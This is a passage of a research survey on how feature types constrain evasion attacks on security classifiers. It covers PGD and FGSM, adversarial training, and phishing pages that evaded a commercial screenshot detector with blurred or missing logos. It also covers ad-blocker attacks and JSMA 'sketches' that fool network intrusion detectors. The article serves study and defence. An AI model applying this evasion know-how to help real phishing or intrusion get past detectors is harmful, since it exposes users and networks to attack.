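# How feature type shapes what attackers can do to security machine learning

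## What a feature is and what an attacker can do to it

Many security tools use machine learning to separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. Spam filters do this with emails, malware scanners with files, intrusion detection systems with network traffic and fraud detectors with payments. Each relies on a classifier, a program that has learned from past examples to assign new inputs to classes. People who send spam or malware want the classifier to misclassify it, and researchers have studied for over twenty years how they might cause such errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites results from 2004 that showed how to fool simple spam filters.

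Much of the best-known later work concerns images, where the attacker can usually change any pixel. In security data, such as a connection record or a loan application, the attacker can set some values freely, but others change only together, cost money to change, or cannot be changed at all. The kind of data largely determines which values fall into which group.

### From a connection to a verdict

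Suppose someone is guessing passwords on a company's server over telnet, an old protocol for remote login. Their machine and the server exchange packets, small blocks of data. An intrusion detection system collects the packets and summarises the exchange as one record of features. A feature is one measured property of an input, given to the model as a number or a category.

KDD Cup 1999 is a public collection of such records. Its feature list, hosted by the University of California, Irvine, includes the connection's duration, protocol and service, the bytes sent each way and the number of failed logins. For the password guesser, the values might be 12 seconds, TCP, telnet, 350 bytes out, 900 bytes back and five failed logins. SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, counts 41 features per record.

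A model needs numbers, so the extraction program has to convert values such as "TCP" into numbers. The protocol feature has three possible values, which are commonly converted by one-hot encoding. This writes each category as a row of zeros with a single one, so TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP becomes (0, 0, 1). The record is now a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model turns the vector into a score, say 0.93, and the system reports an attack if the score is above a threshold. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) also includes a response to the verdict in its description of such systems, such as filtering later traffic from the same address.

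Five types of feature recur in security data.

| Type | Example in a connection record | Legal values |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Duration in seconds | Any number from zero up |
| Integer | Bytes sent to the server | Whole numbers from zero up |
| Binary | Whether source and destination are the same | 0 or 1 |
| Categorical | Protocol | TCP, UDP or ICMP |
| Derived | Share of recent connections to this host that used the same service | Whatever the underlying connections produce |

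A derived feature is a quantity, such as a mean or a rate, that the extraction program computes from other measurements. The KDD documentation, which the dataset repository OpenML reproduces, describes features computed over all connections to the same host in the past two seconds. An attacker guessing passwords cannot set such a feature directly. They can only influence it by opening more or fewer connections, and other people's connections to the host also count.

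A dataset sometimes declares the wrong type for a feature. UCI lists bytes sent as "continuous", although a connection can only send a whole number of bytes. An attack program that relies on this label can produce an impossible record, such as one with 350.4 bytes sent.

### Evasion and the threat model

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, someone guessing passwords might pause between attempts or pad the messages until the detector classifies the traffic as normal. Attacks that tamper with the training data are a separate subject.

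To judge whether an attack is a real danger, one has to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. These assumptions make up the threat model. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, set out an early version for evasion. Their attacker solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

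Here x is the original vector, x′ is the changed one, g is the model's score for "malicious" and d is some measure of how far the attacker has moved. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below the threshold, where a defender could catch the example again by lowering the threshold slightly.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and so can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it and tries them on the target, which often makes the same mistakes.

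Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. One common grey-box assumption is that the attacker knows which features the system computes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this matters particularly in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where a separate extraction step comes before the model. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. The studies contained 61 attacks, of which 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box.

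Capability, the last part of the threat model, covers what the attacker can change. This is where the type of data matters most.

### Four limits on what the attacker can change

A feature's type limits its legal values. A byte count must be a whole number, a port number must lie between 1 and 65,535, and a one-hot category must contain exactly one 1. Programs can enforce such rules with little computation by rounding and clipping.

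Some features depend on each other, so the value of one limits the values others can take. TCP flags, which are control markers in a packet, occur only in TCP traffic, so a record that shows both UDP and a TCP flag is impossible. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) expresses these rules as logical implications, such as "if the protocol is TCP, the other features must take values from particular sets." Dependence can also be arithmetic, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

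A feature is mutable if the attacker can change it. Some features are not mutable even though other values would be legal. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of round-trip time, the time a packet takes to reach the other machine and come back, which depends on the network between them. An attacker also cannot change a date of birth. Sometimes the attacker can change a feature in only one direction. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF but can add some, and that one addition may change several features at once.

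**Cost.** Changing a feature can take money or effort, and raising a value may take more than lowering it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe a hypothetical fraud detector that looks at a payment's amount and the device that sent it. A fraudster can legally switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, but must first get an iPhone.

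The rules about legal values and dependence are domain constraints, which every genuine input obeys, whoever sends it. Which features an attacker can change, and how much effort or money the changes take, vary from one attacker to the next. Sheatsley and colleagues make much the same distinction between constrained domains and constrained adversaries. A feasible example is an adversarial example that obeys the domain constraints and changes only mutable features, though it may still take more effort or money than an attacker is willing to spend.

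Researchers model some of these limits more often than others. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 enforced legal values, 33 restricted which features could change and 28 enforced dependence between features. The reviewers suspect that dependence is enforced least often because it is the hardest to write down. Their review left out attacks that alter the object before feature extraction, so the counts cover only attacks that change feature vectors directly.

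### Measuring the size of a change

Without a limit on distance, submitting a completely different, harmless input could count as an "attack". Image researchers settled on a norm budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the distance between the old vector and the new one. Four ways of measuring this distance are common. If an attacker moves three features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the change is (0.3, 0, −0.4).

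- L0 counts the features that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change: 0.4.

This works reasonably well for pixels. Every pixel value measures the same kind of quantity on the same scale, and a small change to all of them doesn't visibly change the picture. In a table, the columns measure different things. SCI2S gives a range of 0 to 58,329 seconds for duration in the KDD records and 0 to about 693 million for bytes sent. After rescaling, a step of 0.01 means almost ten minutes in one column and nearly seven million bytes in the other, yet the two steps are equal under all four distances.

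An L∞ budget works even less well for categorical features. Changing TCP (1, 0, 0) to UDP (0, 1, 0) has an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible on this scale, even if the attacker can easily make the switch. A budget of 0.1 rules out every real change of protocol and allows only meaningless ones, such as a step to (0.9, 0.1, 0), which describes no protocol. Projection, which moves an invalid vector to a nearby valid one, does not help, because the nearest valid vector to (0.9, 0.1, 0) is TCP again.

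Raising the budget to 1 would permit the switch, but it would also let every numeric feature vary across its whole range. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, describe the same dilemma for L2, where switching between any two categories covers the same large distance (√2, or about 1.41).

Sheatsley and colleagues prefer L0 for data that nobody looks at, since it reflects an attacker who controls only a few features. That seems right, but L0 doesn't measure what a change means. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" counts as a single change, though it may well make a rejection correct.

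An attack designed for images can give tabular features invalid values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) trained an intrusion detector on two numeric and two categorical features and attacked it with 1,000 records. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack from image research, changed the model's classification of 81.8% of them, partly by writing values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns that should hold 0 or 1. In a second run, the researchers repaired each finished example by rounding the byte counts and keeping only the largest entry in each one-hot group, and the rate fell to 42.9%.

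They also report that the 81.8% falls to 0.12% after a discount for unrealistic examples. The discount formula divides the rate by about 700 when examples lie as far from the originals as these did, so the 0.12% is a poor measure of how many examples were valid, and the 42.9% is more informative.

A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, changed the detector's verdict on 89.2% of the records while keeping the categories valid, so validity rules do not make the detector safe. The unrestricted image attack changed a smaller share. Much of HopSkipJump's drop may therefore reflect a poor match between the attack and the data. The experiment did not test whether a real attacker could produce traffic that would yield A2PM's records.

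### Feature space and problem space

An attacker sends packets or files, which are converted to vectors before a model classifies them. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the set of vectors that a model takes as input, from the problem space, the set of real objects that those vectors represent. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write feature extraction as a function φ that maps an object z to its vector x, so that φ(z) = x. In a feature-space attack, the attacker searches for a vector x′ that the model misclassifies, whereas in a problem-space attack, the attacker searches for an object z′ whose vector φ(z′) the model misclassifies.

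Recovering z′ from x′ requires inverting φ, which is usually impossible. Suppose an extraction program records the number of packets, the total bytes and the mean packet size. Packets of 400 and 600 bytes give (2, 1000, 500), and so do two packets of 500 bytes, so the vector does not determine the traffic. No traffic can give (2, 1000, 700), because two packets totalling 1000 bytes have a mean of 500, yet an attack that changes only the mean can produce that vector.

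Software has the same problem on a larger scale. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists the features that detectors take from Windows programs, including file size, the number of sections, readable strings and calls to system functions. Nobody can rebuild a working program from these features. As *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading malware detectors, also notes, extraction often loses information and is not differentiable. The attacker therefore cannot follow a gradient from the model's score back through extraction to learn which part of the file to edit.

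Even if the attacker finds a program whose features come close to x′, the edits that produced it may have altered other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and the detector may still flag it. The program must also remain valid, run and do its original harm. Problem-space attacks therefore tend to start with the real file. The attacker applies edits that should preserve the program's behaviour, then checks the detector's new verdict. Pierazzi and colleagues formally set out the conditions that such an attack must meet.

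This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with images, because their features are the pixel values themselves. The attacker can round a changed vector to whole numbers between 0 and 255 and save it as a picture. Ling and colleagues consider this the main reason attacks that modify vectors succeed so directly against image classifiers.

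## Pixels: image classifiers and phishing detectors that read screenshots

An image classifier's features are pixel values, three whole numbers from 0 to 255 that give each pixel's red, green and blue brightness. Any combination of these values is a valid picture, whereas one wrong byte in a program file can stop the program from running.

The standard threat model for images relies on this freedom. The attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and may change every number in it, independently of the others, by at most ε. Under this limit, called an L∞ limit, the changed image is x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. A common choice of ε is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each brightness value can rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Researchers often test on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. Each image measures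 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker controls 3,072 numbers.

### Why a norm stands for human perception

This line of research began when Szegedy and colleagues found that a neural network could misclassify a photograph after a change that people typically cannot see. To measure how often this happens, researchers need the correct label for every changed image, and asking people to label them all would be slow. Researchers can instead limit the size of the change with a small norm budget. If no change within the budget could make a cat look like something else, every changed image keeps its original label.

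*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the perturbation budget to a paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) likewise uses the L∞ limit to represent how similar two images look to a person, and leaves better measures to future research.

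Small enough changes to pixel values are invisible, but some large changes are also hard to see. If an attacker shifts a whole picture sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, yet wherever black meets white, the shift changes values by 255, about 32 times a budget of 8. Gilmer and colleagues use this example and add that, of two images at the same distance from an original, one can look almost unchanged and the other obviously altered.

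### Projected gradient descent

The attacker wants to maximise the model's loss L(x + δ, y), which measures how badly the model does on the image when the correct class is y. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for value i. Since the attacker can change each value independently, they can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. This gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

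x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The loss then rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is why invisible changes can have a large effect. Suppose the gradients for a CIFAR-10 image have an average absolute value of 0.05. With ε = 8/255, the 3,072 small contributions add up to about 4.8, which cuts the probability of the correct class to less than a hundredth of its original value.

The linear approximation gets worse further from x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

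xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which here means clipping. Any value more than ε away from the original goes back to the limit, and so does any value below 0 or above 255. (The method's name refers to descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

The table shows how one step changes four brightness values, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the settings Mądry and colleagues used to train on CIFAR-10. Their attack starts at a random point within the budget, so the current values already differ from the originals.

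| Original | Current | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 123 | +0.80 | 125 | 125 |
| 64 | 57 | −0.10 | 55 | 56 |
| 200 | 205 | −0.02 | 203 | 203 |
| 250 | 254 | +0.30 | 256 | 255 |

The step moves the second value to 9 below its original, which exceeds the budget, so projection moves it back to 56. The fourth value reaches 256, which is within the budget but above the maximum brightness, so it becomes 255. The first and third values move equally far, although one gradient is forty times the other, because each value has its own budget.

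PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even if another point within the budget would cause a worse error. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better.

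### Adversarial training and the RobustBench standings

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack for defence. They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts, where θ stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over the training data:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attack's output. The training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. With seven PGD steps, each update needs roughly eight times the usual computation. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the program finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

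The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. At this perturbation budget, training on one-step FGSM examples made the network resistant to FGSM but left it with no defence against PGD.

Many later defences looked stronger than they were because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addresses this by testing every model with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset. ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

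| Dataset | Budget | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest model Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leading scores in mid-2026 were about two years old. The rise on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 75.28% probably understates the progress since 2017, because AutoAttack tends to be harder to resist than PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores under both attacks for a group of ImageNet models from the leaderboard, tested on the same 1,000 images. One model scored 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

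Making a model robust still reduces its accuracy, though part of the gap between robust models and the best ordinary ones comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a related design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Whether attackers need invisible changes

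Gilmer and colleagues looked for attackers who would have to work under these rules. They sorted possible attacks by what the attacker must preserve.

| Requirement on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell it from a given original | None that they found compelling |
| It keeps the content of a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| It looks genuine | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
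| It carries a certain payload | Sending an advertisement as an image past a spam filter |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream a pay-per-view match illegally can crop the picture or put a large border around it. Their viewers won't mind the change, since they want the stream to stay up. A spammer has no original image to stay close to and can design one from scratch. In several of these cases a subtle change would help the attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but if no subtle change works, the attacker can make an obvious one.

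Papers on defences often mention a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this attack easier. In Bunzel's figures, the leading robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, against 0.5% for the best ordinary model.

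Gilmer and colleagues tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. The model had kept at least 89% accuracy against every attack in the original tests. When the researchers changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits. The researchers also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no access to the model's internals. This attack took a median of six queries to cause an error.

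Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, states in the paper that he disagrees with part of its argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet they reliably fool most undefended models. He would choose between ordinary accuracy and robustness by estimating how often attackers appear. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

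This seems a good answer to the test set attack, because someone who needs to get one particular picture past a filter gains little from knowing that the filter fails on 6% of other pictures. But it does not explain why the attacker would keep the changes small.

Another defence of the research does not rely on a security motive. Goodfellow notes that small changes can reveal basic flaws in neural networks, which may matter for security later. The essay *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* criticises many papers on imperceptible changes for not explaining whether they address a research problem or a real-world threat. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to vision systems in use.

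### What phishers did to a commercial detector

Phishing pages imitate the websites of known companies to steal passwords or card numbers. Some detectors take a screenshot of a page and compare it with pages of well-known brands. If a page looks like PayPal's but belongs to someone else, it is probably phishing.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes such a detector at a security company it calls Sigma. Deep learning models measure how closely the screenshot resembles each brand's pages. The system treats the page as phishing if the highest confidence score is high, and lets it through if that score is low, assuming that it belongs to some unknown brand. Pages with scores in between wait for human analysts, and users can still open them in the meantime. A phisher therefore wants a page that looks enough like the brand to fool people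 but still gets a low score from the model.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined what phishers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning phishing detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. They inspected these pages by hand and found that the vast majority simply differed from anything in the training data.

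Two of the researchers then examined 100 of the remaining pages and tried to infer how each had avoided recognition. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The most common tactics affected the marks that identify a brand. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, and the logo was blurry on 23. Another 20 pages used cropping, 16 had no company name and 13 had no logo. Less common tactics included stretched logos and patterned backgrounds. The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one tactic. All of these changes are visible, and none requires knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that such tricks have been known for decades.

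These counts are weaker evidence about intent. Only the phisher knows whether a blurry logo is a deliberate trick or just a poor copy. The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because it came from pages with middling scores. An attacker who used gradients well would push the score so low that the system would let the page through without human review. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot yet prove it. The sample does show that phishers don't need gradients to cause problems for a commercial detector.

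A phishing page must also deceive a person. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people in the United States, who knew the study was about phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among genuine ones and recognised 51% of the phishing pages. The other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, and recognised 63% of those from the commercial detector's sample. The evasion tactics therefore seem to have made the pages somewhat less convincing, but the comparison is imperfect because the evasive pages imitated eight brands and the ordinary ones fifteen.

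The second group also saw pages that the researchers had altered themselves. Participants recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors as phishing. They recognised only 50% to 56% of the pages with a new background image, a row of small pictures at the bottom or a visible password, about the same as for ordinary phishing. A new background changes far more pixels than a typing error, so a pixel norm would rank these two changes in the wrong order. The altered pages had evaded a detector that reads a page's code, so the result concerns human perception, not screenshot models.

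Draganovic and colleagues questioned 126 people about real phishing pages that had escaped Sigma's automatic blocking, without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily spotted others.

### Ad blocking and control over part of the picture

Most ad blockers look for advertisements in a page's code, which publishers can rewrite to avoid detection. A perceptual ad blocker instead classifies the page's appearance after the browser has drawn it. *AdVersarial* (2018), by Tramèr and colleagues, examines how well this approach withstands attack.

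Several parties contribute to one web page. An advertiser supplies the image in an ad, a publisher arranges the page around it, and on a social network each user supplies their own posts. Each can change some pixels and not others. One can write this by adding a mask m to the standard model, with mᵢ = 1 for values that the attacker controls and 0 for the rest:

x′ = x + m · δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The only change to PGD is that it leaves every value with mᵢ = 0 as it was. In the linear approximation, the loss then rises by ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over only the values the attacker controls. An advertiser whose image fills a tenth of the screenshot may therefore have much less influence than an attacker in the standard model, unless the classifier relies mainly on that tenth.

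Partial control was enough in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, who report success rates of 100% against seven ad detectors after altering ads, pages' own content, and the small logos that mark content as advertising. In one attack, a malicious user posts an altered image on Facebook, and the ad blocker then removes a different user's post, which is not an ad. One user's post normally cannot delete another's, but a classifier that processes the whole page at once can make this possible, because pixels in one region can affect how it classifies another.

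Ad blocking also comes closer to requiring faint changes than Gilmer and colleagues' examples do. Publishers and advertisers want visitors to see the page as designed, so they have a reason to alter it as little as possible. If the blocker runs in the browser, they can install a copy and study the model, which gives them white-box access. In slides on which attacks matter, Carlini (2021) credits ad blocking with new ideas, a real system and a threat model. But if faint changes failed, a publisher could still make visible ones, such as a different layout.

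### Where the pixel model misjudges the attacker

A phisher has less control over a screenshot than the standard attack model assumes. The phisher writes the page, but the defender's software renders it and takes the screenshot. The phisher can place any image on the page, but the window size, fonts and scaling may depend on the defender's machine, and rescaling can erase a change of two brightness steps. The phisher may also get no response to learn from. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that some systems are invisible to attackers, and that the machine learning model is often only one part of the defence. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers, and the upper ones can stop most attacks before deep learning plays much of a role.

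Attackers can change far more than the same model allows. Blurring the edge of a black logo on a white page can shift pixel values by about 127 steps, about 16 times a budget of 8, and deleting the logo shifts them by 255. A detector could resist every change within 8/255 and still fail on most of the 100 phishing pages. The budget also assumes that the attacker starts from a given picture and wants the model to misclassify it. But phishers can design a new page whenever the old one stops working, and the Facebook attack targets somebody else's post.

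## Network connection records: two experiments with opposite conclusions

An attacker who alters a picture can set each pixel independently, but one who alters network traffic has to follow the rules of the protocols. A research group at Pennsylvania State University tested twice whether such constraints make traffic classifiers harder to fool than image classifiers, and reached opposite conclusions. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues wrote that "constraints do not appear to make a domain robust". A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) concluded that "constrained domains are inherently more robust against adversarial examples". Three people worked on both studies, which used the same collection of connection records.

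### Rules that follow from the protocol

The dataset is NSL-KDD, a revision of the KDD Cup 1999 records with the same 41 features. Each record belongs to one of five classes: benign traffic, denial of service (flooding a machine until it stops responding), probing for weaknesses, and two kinds of break-in. One-hot encoding turns the 41 features into 123 model inputs.

The 2020 study by Sheatsley and colleagues covers three of the limits described earlier: legal values, correlated features and features outside the attacker's control. Its main experiment enforced only the first two.

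To describe the correlations, they divide features into primary and secondary ones. The value of a primary feature limits the values that other features can take. A secondary feature imposes no such limits. They write each constraint as an implication that holds for every record x:

x_k ⇒ (x₁ ∈ Y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∈ Y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∈ Yₙ)

Here k is a primary feature, such as "the protocol is TCP", and Yᵢ is the set of values that feature i may take when k holds. For NSL-KDD they chose the protocol as the only primary feature, because many other features describe protocol details.

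A program then learned the rules from the training data, treating a feature as compatible with a protocol if at least one training record showed the two together. By this test, TCP is compatible with 112 model inputs, UDP with 27 and ICMP with 29, so an attacker has far more inputs to choose from in TCP traffic. The test also forbids any combination that never occurred in the training data, even if the network standards allow it.

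### An attack that changes one feature at a time

The 2020 study adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which Papernot and others introduced in 2016. JSMA tries to change as few features as possible, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on images, changes every feature a little. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each feature on the model's score for each class.

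Suppose the attacker wants a malicious record to come out as benign. For each feature i, the attack computes two numbers:

- aᵢ, the rate at which the benign score changes as the feature rises
- bᵢ, the same rate for the scores of all other classes added together

The original attack either only raises features or only lowers them, depending on a setting. If it raises them, it considers features with a positive aᵢ and a negative bᵢ. The adaptive version also considers features with the opposite signs, and lowers those. Both versions pick the feature with the largest |aᵢ| · |bᵢ|. The numbers below are invented.

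| Feature | aᵢ | bᵢ | Original version, raising only | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service is IRC (a chat system) | +0.6 | −0.5 | Raise, 0.30 | Raise, 0.30 |
| Bytes sent | −0.8 | +0.7 | Not a candidate | Lower, 0.56 |
| Duration | +0.2 | +0.1 | Not a candidate | Not a candidate |

The original version would change the service, and the adaptive version would reduce the bytes sent. The attack then recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the model classifies the record as benign or the number of changed features reaches a limit.

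After each choice, a second routine enforces the protocol rules. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of a UDP record whose service is TFTP, a simple file-transfer system. The saliency scores favour changing the service to FTP, another file-transfer system, which occurs only with TCP. The routine therefore switches the protocol to TCP, sets every TCP-incompatible feature to zero and restricts all further changes to TCP-compatible features. If a chosen feature is compatible with several protocols, the routine keeps the current one if possible. All these repairs count towards the limit on changed features.

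### Near-total success on network data

The researchers' second set of network records was UNSW-NB15, which the Australian Centre for Cyber Security made with a commercial traffic generator. For comparison, they also attacked image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They split each training set into five parts and trained a neural network on each part. The attacker had white-box access.

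The table gives the range of success rates across the five networks. The figures come from *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the 2022 version of the study by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues. The last column covers "sketches", ready-made changes that an attacker can apply to any record.

| Dataset | Model inputs | Accuracy on unaltered data | Success of adaptive JSMA | Success of sketches |
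|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 123 | 77% | 99–100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 75% | 100% | 88–100% |
| MNIST | 784 | 98% | 99–100% | 24–42% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 82% | 94–99% | 27–44% |

On one of the NSL-KDD networks, the attack changed an average of about 4.2 of the 123 inputs. But that network was a poor detector even without an attack, classifying 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test records (39%) as benign. The attack ran only on the other 3,884. Gilmer and colleagues' "test set attack", which uses unaltered inputs, would work quite well against such a detector.

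In nearly all the adversarial examples on this network, the attack set the service to IRC and raised a count of operations on access-control files. Records with these properties were overwhelmingly benign in the training data, and the network had apparently learned to rely on that.

The sketches exploit such regularities. To make one, the researchers counted how often the adaptive JSMA had raised or lowered each feature, then kept the n most frequent changes. Six changes were enough for 100% success on NSL-KDD, and three sometimes fooled the model on more than 80% of test records. An attacker could prepare a sketch in advance and reuse it without further computation. A defender could also build one to learn which features make the model vulnerable and monitor them, although the attacker could respond by changing a larger number of less influential features.

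Adversarial examples for network data also transferred well between neural networks. On the two network datasets, an average of 73% of the examples made for one neural network also fooled another trained on different records, whereas the rate on traffic signs never exceeded 3%. Transfer to other kinds of model was less consistent. On NSL-KDD, 17% to 55% of the JSMA examples fooled models such as decision trees and logistic regression.

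These results show that a detector can be very easy to fool even when the attack obeys protocol rules. They are weaker evidence of how the rules themselves affect attacks. The network models had fewer inputs than the image models and learned from more imbalanced data, and either difference could have made them fragile enough to cancel out any protection from the rules. Measuring that protection would require running the same attack on the same records with and without the rules, which the study did not do.

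### Is the altered record still the same attack?

A legal record may no longer describe the intended attack. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a TFTP server, changing the record from TFTP to FTP makes it describe a connection to a different program, which probably doesn't have that flaw.

The record of the person guessing passwords over telnet shows five failed logins. Under the NSL-KDD rules, only TCP records can have a count of failed logins above zero. If the attack switched this record to UDP, the repair routine would set the count to zero, producing a legal UDP record with no trace of password guessing.

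A record can also obey all the 2020 rules and still be impossible. The rules only check whether each feature is compatible with the protocol. TCP is compatible with both "connection refused" and a high count of file operations, so a record with both would satisfy the rules. But no commands pass over a refused connection, so nobody can have operated on any files.

Sheatsley and colleagues agree that an altered denial-of-service attack must still deny service. They say this is hard to check by replaying the traffic, because the result depends on the network, and the network behind such old data is hard to rebuild. They instead tested it indirectly by freezing a random subset of the 41 features, as if those features defined the attack, and letting the adaptive JSMA change only the rest. They repeated this for 55,723 subsets and 317 records that the model had classified correctly with high confidence,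 making about 17.7 million attempts. The attacker's success rate began to fall once the attacker could change only about 12 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five.

This test partly supports their view. If an attacker controls five random features out of 41, any particular feature, such as failed logins, stays frozen 88% of the time. The IRC service and the file count also can't be the only sources of the detector's weakness, since a random set of five includes at least one of them just 23% of the time.

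But even with one feature frozen, changes to the others can alter the attack. For example, if the failed logins are frozen and the service is switched from telnet to IRC, the record describes someone guessing passwords on a chat server. The test also assumes that the attacker can control whichever five features are selected, although 19 of the 41 are statistics over several connections. A more direct test would freeze the features that define each type of attack and let the attacker change only those that their own machine determines.

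The 2022 version says that turning an altered record back into traffic by hand is intractable, but suggests that attackers could give the desired properties to a traffic generator such as the one used to create UNSW-NB15. It does not test this, so neither version shows that any of the altered records corresponds to a working attack.

### Learning rules by elimination

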